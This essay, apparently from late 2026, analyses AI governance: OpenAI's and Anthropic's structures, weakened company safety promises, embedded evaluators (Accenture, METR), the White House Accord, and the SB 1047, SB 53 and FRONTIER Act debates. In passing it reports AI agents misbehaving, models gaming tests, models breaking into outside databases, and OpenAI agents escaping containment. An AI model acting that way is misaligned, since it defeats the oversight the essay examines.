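In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the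 rest.

The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members. The restructuring also removed the cap on profits, which gave investors and employees more to lose if the foundation used the formal power that failed in 2023. The main new protection is outside enforcement by the attorneys general, who made safety conditions part of their agreement and could go to court over a breach.

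Anthropic tried to avoid a similar conflict with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. A separate share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the five classes of stock is for sale to the public. Ordinary investors therefore can't vote out the trust's directors, although they can sell their shares.

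Anthropic's founders and employees are a bigger threat to the trust's independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Some form of override has existed since 2023, when Anthropic announced that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. An alliance like that of OpenAI's chief executive and staff, who defeated their board by threatening to leave, could win a vote at Anthropic.

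An override also has a reasonable purpose, since trustees can make mistakes and voters can't remove them. Someone who thinks OpenAI's directors acted badly might welcome one. Mowshowitz has a different doubt. To him, the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Choosing sensible directors is useful, but it doesn't mean anyone on the board can tell when a model is dangerous.

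### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

Since 2023 the leading companies have also published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. The table shows what happened to some of the best-known promises.

| Promise | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger protections for models that could help people make biological weapons | Mostly kept. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but shortly beforehand it narrowed the security standard to leave out some threats from insiders |
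| Anthropic, 2023: a pause in training if safety measures fall behind | Dropped as a general promise in February 2026. The new policy relies more on published plans and regular risk reports |
| OpenAI, July 2023: a fifth of its existing computing for research on controlling superintelligence | Dropped. The team broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised computing |
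| OpenAI, December 2023: adequate safeguards before it releases a high-risk model | Weakened. Since April 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| xAI, May 2024: a safety framework by February 2025 | Late. It published a draft on time and a final version in August 2025 |

Competition explains several of these changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI's clause about rivals follows the same reasoning. A rule that a company can relax when a competitor is careless offers the least protection in a close race, when people need it most.

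Companies can also be more careful than their written rules require. In September 2026, Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after AI agents misbehaved. People who trust the executives may find this more important than the weaker policies, while others will point out that the same executives can speed up again whenever they like.

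Amodei says Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry gives its example more influence but also speeds up everyone else. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't enforce that promise and would have difficulty finding out what the company believed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that the strategy is a worthwhile trade-off, because he considers the standards Anthropic encourages others to copy far too low.

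### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to try Amodei's September plan for embedded evaluators, which Karpf had criticised. The evaluators would have permanent access, so they could watch models during training and speak directly to employees. Ordinary external testers usually see only a finished model and must rely on the developer's account of how it was made.

The first evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test models and safeguards, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

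*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while arguing that the money should come from a shared fund or from government. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be less than 1% of the firm's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the specialist unit doing the work, could depend on the contract far more. Accenture could also lose business if its findings delayed a model that its consultants wanted to use.

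METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has fewer financial ties. It has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for evaluations, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. In October, six of its employees began working in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities the company looks for in an evaluator. For example, evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

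Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

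METR's first reports under the new arrangement suggest that it is willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

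Readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information from the published reports. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a real concern if faster AI research is itself dangerous. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

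The public therefore no longer has to take Anthropic's word alone, but it now has to trust METR's judgement. Cotra had warned about this in September. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Without published evidence, other scientists can't find the mistakes in an evaluator's methods or develop better ones.

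### Anthropic's voluntary delays

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

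Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The wait gives people time to find problems before the model helps build its successor.

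Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the lead, and a 14-day delay about 15%. The six-week delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept a real competitive setback. It also complicates Mowshowitz's earlier reading of the share filing, that Anthropic would invite evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

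Both delays still depend on Anthropic. It decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment. METR's staff might notice if the company broke the 14-day rule, but they couldn't make it wait.

### The White House Accord

In 2023 Joe Biden's administration persuaded leading AI companies to voluntarily accept outside testing and other safeguards. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies meant to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. Some of the promises applied only to models more powerful than a company's current best. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

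Six companies signed the White House Accord with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Its four layers of checks are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the deal as "police yourselves".

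Each company must set up an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, in addition to hiring an outside auditor. The next table compares these checks with Anthropic's own.

| Check | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with further investment by Accenture | Anthropic, by ending the partnership |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR, which employs the evaluators | METR pays its staff; Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | Anthropic can withdraw access |
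| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic applies the rule itself | Anthropic | Anthropic can end the experiment |
| Internal safety teams under the accord | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside auditors under the accord | The company | The company | The company, unless later standards limit this |

The company has the final say in every row. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board could choose auditors or protect them from dismissal, they would depend less on the companies but more on the president, which would reassure few of the Democrats who distrust his administration. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded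 evaluators.

Another problem is that companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first auditors may have little to measure a company against except its own policy. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in OpenAI's June proposal for yearly audits, which would test whether a company followed its own framework. If OpenAI relaxed its rules to match a careless rival, an auditor could still truthfully report that OpenAI had followed them.

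## Who supported and opposed California's SB 1047, and whom they trusted

SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have turned AI companies' safety promises into legal duties. California's legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many of the people involved explained their reasons in writing. During the debate, Wiener changed which institutions the bill relied on.

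### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models that another developer had made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to:

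- write a safety plan before training, follow it and publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed;
- be able to promptly shut down every copy of the model under their control;
- test the model, and not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
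- let employees report dangers to the state without punishing them.

The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that is up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages.

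SB 1047 would not have required officials to approve a model before its release. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved some of the rules, including changes to the computing threshold. Members couldn't have a financial stake in a company they regulated. But the governor would have appointed five of them, with the Senate's consent, and could have dismissed those five at any time. The board would therefore have had little protection from a governor who wanted to favour or punish the industry.

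### What the August amendments changed

Earlier versions of the bill gave officials more power. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June, a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed companies' yearly certificates, charged them fees, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general about violations. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before they released a model. This would have been close to licensing by private firms, because the division would have decided which auditors could issue the certificates. The committee denied that it was a licensing regime, and officials wouldn't have judged each model themselves.

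In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only with major changes. It accepted that AI might soon make catastrophes possible, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. But it didn't trust the proposed division, which would have no experience of building frontier models and might act on a "political agenda". Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans, and courts to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It thought this should appeal even to sceptics, who could skip the precautions at their own risk. A critic could answer that a catastrophe would also harm people outside the company.

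Wiener made many of these changes on 15 August. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table shows the main changes and the distrust each seems to have addressed.

| Change | Distrust it answered |
|---|---|
| Removed the Frontier Model Division and moved its three main tasks to an existing agency | A new regulator might be unskilled, political or keen to expand |
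| Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Officials might punish companies over safety judgements that nobody can yet make reliably |
| Replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care" | Officials and courts might demand proof that no developer could give |
| Set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning that no agency could change | A regulator might extend the rules to small developers |
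| Made companies publish their safety plans and audit reports | Companies might mislead the public, and officials might keep what they learned to themselves |
| Made the state's rules for auditors binding and added penalties for auditors who lie | Auditors might be lenient with the companies that pay them |

The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach" but said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs".

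Changes to the bill that reassured Anthropic made others more suspicious. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had been somewhat weakened after suggestions from an AI company. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, thought the amendments appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities or open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

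The amendments came close to testing whether opponents mainly distrusted the regulator, because they reduced its power without changing the danger from AI. If distrust of the proposed new division had been the main objection, many opponents should have switched sides once it was removed. Anthropic moved most of the way toward supporting the bill, but OpenAI and several leading Democrats in Congress argued against it even after Wiener had removed the division. The test was imperfect because the amendments also reduced companies' costs and legal risks, which Anthropic would have liked however much it trusted officials.

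### The main supporters and opponents

Supporters disagreed about what the bill was for. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) were mainly worried about catastrophe. A week before the bill was amended, they already considered it "the bare minimum". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, who wanted to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power".

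Among the opponents, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the knowledge to manage dangers such as biological weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned about the bill's effect on smaller developers (Li 2024, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible, but that SB 1047 was not.

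| Who | Position | Main stated reason | Institutions trusted or distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Wrote the bill | Companies should have to keep promises they had already made | Distrusted large companies; trusted the state to oversee them |
| Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | For | Catastrophic risks might appear within years | Distrusted voluntary commitments; Bengio and his co-signers also saw Congress as gridlocked |
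| Elon Musk | For | AI could endanger the public | Little stated |
| Actors' union SAG-AFTRA and over 100 Hollywood figures | For | The most powerful models could be seriously dangerous | Little stated |
| Anthropic | Against, then cautiously favourable | The danger is real, but strict rules are premature | Distrusted a new agency; doubted that Congress would act in time; trusted companies to find good methods if they were liable |
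| OpenAI | Against | National security and competitiveness need federal rules | Trusted federal agencies more than state ones |
| Meta | Against | The bill would harm innovation, especially in open models | Little stated |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | The bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership | Trusted competition |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | The bill would hurt small developers and open-source work | Worried about the advantage of the largest companies |
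| Andrew Ng | Against | Laws should target harmful uses, not the technology | Little stated |
| Nancy Pelosi | Against | The bill was well-intentioned but "ill informed" | Trusted Congress and the experts it consulted |
| Zoe Lofgren | Against | There was too little evidence of catastrophic risk | Trusted federal bodies; feared that large firms would influence the regulator |
| Gavin Newsom | Vetoed it | A model's size is a poor guide to its danger | Trusted expert, evidence-based guidance; named no institution he distrusted |

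The blanks matter, because it would be easy to fill them with a plausible guess and then find that trust explains everybody's position.

### Where trust explains more than fear of AI

Anthropic and Bengio are the best example of two parties agreeing about the danger of AI but not about how to regulate it. Both expected serious danger within years and thought companies wouldn't deal with it properly if left alone. Yet Bengio and his co-signers supported a version of the bill with a new agency, and Anthropic refused to. Bengio's group cited Boeing as a warning about letting companies regulate themselves, whereas Anthropic thought AI companies were better placed than almost anyone to work out which precautions were effective. Their views of the danger were too similar to explain the disagreement, but commercial interest could, since the agency would have regulated Anthropic and not Bengio.

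OpenAI and Anthropic had more in common. Both were San Francisco companies that the bill would have covered, both had voluntary safety policies like the plans it required, and both said that federal rules would be better in principle. They disagreed about whether to wait for federal rules. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the government's new AI Safety Institute, while Anthropic feared that Congress wouldn't act in time. Anthropic's doubt has held up better, since Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Congress still hasn't passed a comparable law.

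But trust in Washington may not have been OpenAI's real reason. Microsoft told KQED that it too would prefer federal legislation, but it took no position on the bill. The three bills in Congress that OpenAI named in its letter would have supported the AI Safety Institute, research resources and education, rather than impose duties like those in SB 1047. In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. A wish for lighter regulation explains this record at least as well as confidence in federal agencies does.

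LAist reported that former OpenAI employees supported the bill. They had worked inside the company and no longer had to defend its interests, but people who leave a company and criticise it publicly were probably more worried than most of its staff to begin with.

### Where other explanations work as well or better

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, disagreed with the bill's supporters about the risks of AI. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw too little evidence for such a restrictive law. They also feared regulatory capture, because a regulator overseeing only a few large firms might come under their influence.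 They might have had this concern even if they had been convinced of the risk.

Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution against federal preemption, so a general preference for federal law doesn't explain Lofgren's position very well. They thought AI was different because the federal interest in it was substantial and the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules.

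Home districts may also explain some of the opposition, but probably not all of it. Lofgren, who represents San Jose, wrote in her letter that technology was the engine of California's prosperity, particularly in the Bay Area. Yet only three of the eight House Democrats from California who urged Newsom to veto the bill came from in or near Silicon Valley. The others represented areas around San Diego, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Santa Ana. Wiener wrote the bill while representing San Francisco, the home of OpenAI and Anthropic.

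The eight could still have worried about the state's economy as a whole. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. Bengio and his co-signers replied that moving wouldn't help a company escape the law, which applied to anyone doing business in California. This is a good answer to the concern that companies would move their headquarters, but a company could also have stopped offering its models in the state.

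Pelosi may have had a personal reason to oppose the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener was interested in her House seat and might one day run against her daughter for it. But in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024), she relied on Lofgren, Li and the work of Congress. The eight House members had made similar arguments a day earlier, so her view can be explained without the rivalry, though it may have affected how publicly she expressed that view.

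Neither Li's article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, according to Lovely in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. The firm had start-ups to protect and believed in competition, and one of its founders, Marc Andreessen, dismissed the idea that AI could decide to kill people. Each of these was a reason to oppose the bill, so nobody can tell from a letter which one decided the firm's position.

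Some of the dispute was about the bill's terms. Lofgren thought businesses would avoid building on an AI model if its developer could switch it off at any time. But the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to copies that others had downloaded. Open-source developers had a better objection to the liability rules, because a company can't take back a model it has published and might have to pay for what other people do with it.

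Musk's support is easier to explain by his fear of AI than by his business interests. His company xAI was building frontier models, so the bill would probably have restricted it. It would also have restricted OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and the public could get "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He ruled out two of the usual explanations for the veto by disagreeing with people who saw no problem to solve and accepting that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't.

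The success of OpenAI's small o1-mini model supports his point about size. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard even to define. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to count the computing that produces artificial training data.

But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If that threshold had been his main objection to SB 1047, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. It seems more likely that he objected to how much SB 1047 required, or that pressure from the industry and fellow Democrats mattered more than he admitted.

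### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A federal bill with the same duties as SB 1047 would be a good test of whether opponents who said they preferred federal law meant it. Those who mainly wanted fewer duties would probably find a new objection instead of supporting the bill. Companies' private lobbying would also be useful evidence, since a company worried about incompetent officials would be expected to ask for better staff or court review before asking for weaker duties.

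Researchers could compare legislators who describe the danger in similar terms, to see whether those from districts with many AI jobs vote differently on AI bills from those whose districts have few. Trust is harder to isolate, though researchers could ask the people in the table whether they would accept the same safety plan and penalties under a regulator they admired. Anthropic's two letters come closest to an answer, but both the duties and the regulator changed between them.

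### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to recommend a better approach, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024 in place of 72 hours.

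The new law has no compulsory audits, shutdown requirement or Board of Frontier Models. It also drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, along with the attorney general's power to seek damages for breaches of that duty. The attorney general can still seek fines of up to $1 million for violations, such as publishing false statements about safety.

Several opponents became more supportive because there was much less to object to. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill outright. It still preferred federal rules, but said that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. OpenAI and Meta responded fairly positively to the signed law. Their response is equally consistent with distrust of state officials, who now had less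 power, and with a desire for cheaper rules.

Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and can then check what they report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach a year after the law passed. In that time, AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that automates AI research.

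These gaps are mostly in verification. A company also can't report an incident until its own monitoring detects it, and OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July 2026. The state still has to decide basic questions, such as how detailed a company's safety policy must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. So the first year is better evidence that companies will accept a disclosure law than that the law makes AI safer.

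California also has to find people who can do the checking. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has gone to OpenAI. These moves show that the state and the companies draw on the same small group of experts, though they don't discredit the report.

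Illinois and New York have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies somewhat more on officials. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers. If that office catches misleading reports that California misses, that would be some evidence that Wiener lost something valuable by removing the Frontier Model Division.

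## How distrust shaped the federal frontier AI bills of 2026

California, New York and Illinois may not keep their new role for long. In 2026, Anthropic and members of Congress each drafted a federal law that would take over much of what the states had begun to do. The two drafts define a catastrophe in almost the same way but divide power very differently.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In July they drew a shorter bill from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Anthropic's text was confidential until Politico published it on 16 October. The company had been showing it to congressional offices as a translation of the framework it released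 in June.

The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the draft. Both bills would let the government stop a model that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in damage.

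| Question | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates a company? | Outside organisations that the company hires | Outside organisations, which the company may pay |
| Who approves the evaluators? | The Commerce Department, which can also revoke their licences | Nobody; they register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who may block a model? | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
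| What must officials show? | An imminent catastrophic risk, with "adequate evidence" if the company asks for a hearing | A foreseeable, imminent risk; the court must also consider the harm that blocking would do |
| Do courts defer to the agency? | Largely; they can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | No; they decide every question "without deference" |
| Can officials update the rules? | Yes, but they can only raise the thresholds for coverage | They can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
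| Which state laws does it override? | Those on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks | Mostly the same, plus state power to suspend a model over such risks |

In November Amodei published an "early outline" for a third approach. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The outline goes further than the October draft, which Politico described as covering a model's release or use. But a bill based on it would still have to turn each principle into legal duties and specify how much evidence officials need before they can act.

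### Evaluators

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan was good enough. This second check addresses the weakness in OpenAI's proposed audits, which a company could pass by following a poor plan.

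The licence is meant to prevent lenient evaluations. Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended a remedy that the company failed to carry out. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time. Yet companies would still choose and pay their evaluators, and the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless evaluator would face few consequences if Commerce were slow to revoke its licence.

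The evaluators would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because the bill treats protection as acceptable when they do. An evaluator who expected $100 billion in benefits could therefore approve a model with a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, since the expected loss would be only $50 billion. The test would be difficult to apply because honest evaluators could easily disagree about such figures.

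Anthropic's draft forbids companies to make an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but it doesn't require auditors to be licensed or set professional standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had tried to prevent this in its June framework with the rating and assignment system that The Decoder describes.

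One argument for self-certification is that licences give officials power over the evaluators who judge the companies. An administration could threaten an evaluator that cleared a company it disliked, or license only friendly evaluators. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this by listing the grounds for revoking a licence. It also requires yearly reports on the evaluators' independence from the industry, but those reports don't have to cover independence from the president.

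### Blocking a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could first issue a provisional order, without warning the company if the danger was too urgent to give notice. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings.

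The bill protects the public by letting officials act before a court has examined the evidence, but that is also its main danger for companies. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A hostile secretary could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days and let the order expire without ever defending it in court. The secretary couldn't repeat the order without materially different facts, but one order could be enough to ruin a product launch. Anthropic's two models were offline for 18 days in June.

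The bill's sponsors also tried to stop that kind of improvised shutdown. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days. However, officials would have to use the procedure only when they give catastrophic risk as a substantial reason. The bill probably wouldn't have prevented the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon gave other reasons.

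Anthropic's draft makes abuse harder by requiring Commerce to go to court to block a model. Commerce would have to make its own case, even if an independent evaluator had already reported the danger. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. A defender could answer that the court has already considered the danger when it decides whether there is an imminent risk of mass casualties. But judges with no experience of AI might still hesitate to block a model if the law lists only the harm from doing so.

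The earlier model of licensing can show why people who agree about the danger might disagree about this court. Suppose the court prevents nine-tenths of the harm from a bad regulator, but causes delays, so that a good regulator removes only 0.3 of the risk instead of 0.5. With the risk at 10% and the harm from a bad regulator at 2, the court lowers Ana's result from +1.9 to about +1.0, so she prefers the law without it. If she puts the harm at 20, the court raises her result from −3.5 to +0.5, so she accepts the law only with the court. These numbers are invented, but a company that officials have already shut down could reasonably put the harm at 20.

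### Keeping the rules up to date

A new under secretary for AI security would write the FRONTIER Act's detailed rules and review the requirements for safety plans every year. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the bill for creating the position in a single line among its definitions, although the under secretary would have to license evaluators and write several sets of rules, the first due within 180 days. Company fees would cover only the cost of registration, so the office would need other money to hire engineers.

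The sponsors also limited the office's power to cover more models. The law would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. This would protect smaller developers from a regulator that wanted to expand its authority, but it would also exempt small models like o1-mini, however capable they became. Anthropic asked for a stricter law on this point. The June framework that Amodei presented sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

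Anthropic's leaked draft leaves even less room for change. Hashim points out that if a federal law overrides state rules and officials can't update it, only Congress can respond to new dangers. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told him that a law which preempts many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, and Hashim praises its rules on company security and its provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research.

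### What happens to state law

Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one national standard rather than several state ones. Preemption is also a bargaining chip, because some members of Congress won't vote for new federal duties without it. An earlier attempt, a ten-year limit on state AI rules in a 2025 budget bill, offered the states little in return, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

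The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

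The July bill overrides fewer laws, but it has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the bill's main targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children, control how businesses use AI and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could receive companies' reports and sue over violations. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would be paused while the federal case continued. A lenient US attorney general might sue to pause a state's case, then settle for a small penalty.

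Whether overlapping regulators are good depends on which mistakes people fear. If a federal and a state regulator each have an independent 50% chance of being good, there is a 75% chance that at least one is good and a 75% chance that at least one is bad. People who worry about missed dangers will therefore want both, while those who worry about abuse, or about a bad official in any one of 50 states, will prefer a single federal regulator and must then care a great deal about who runs it.

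### Whether Anthropic feared the government more than AI

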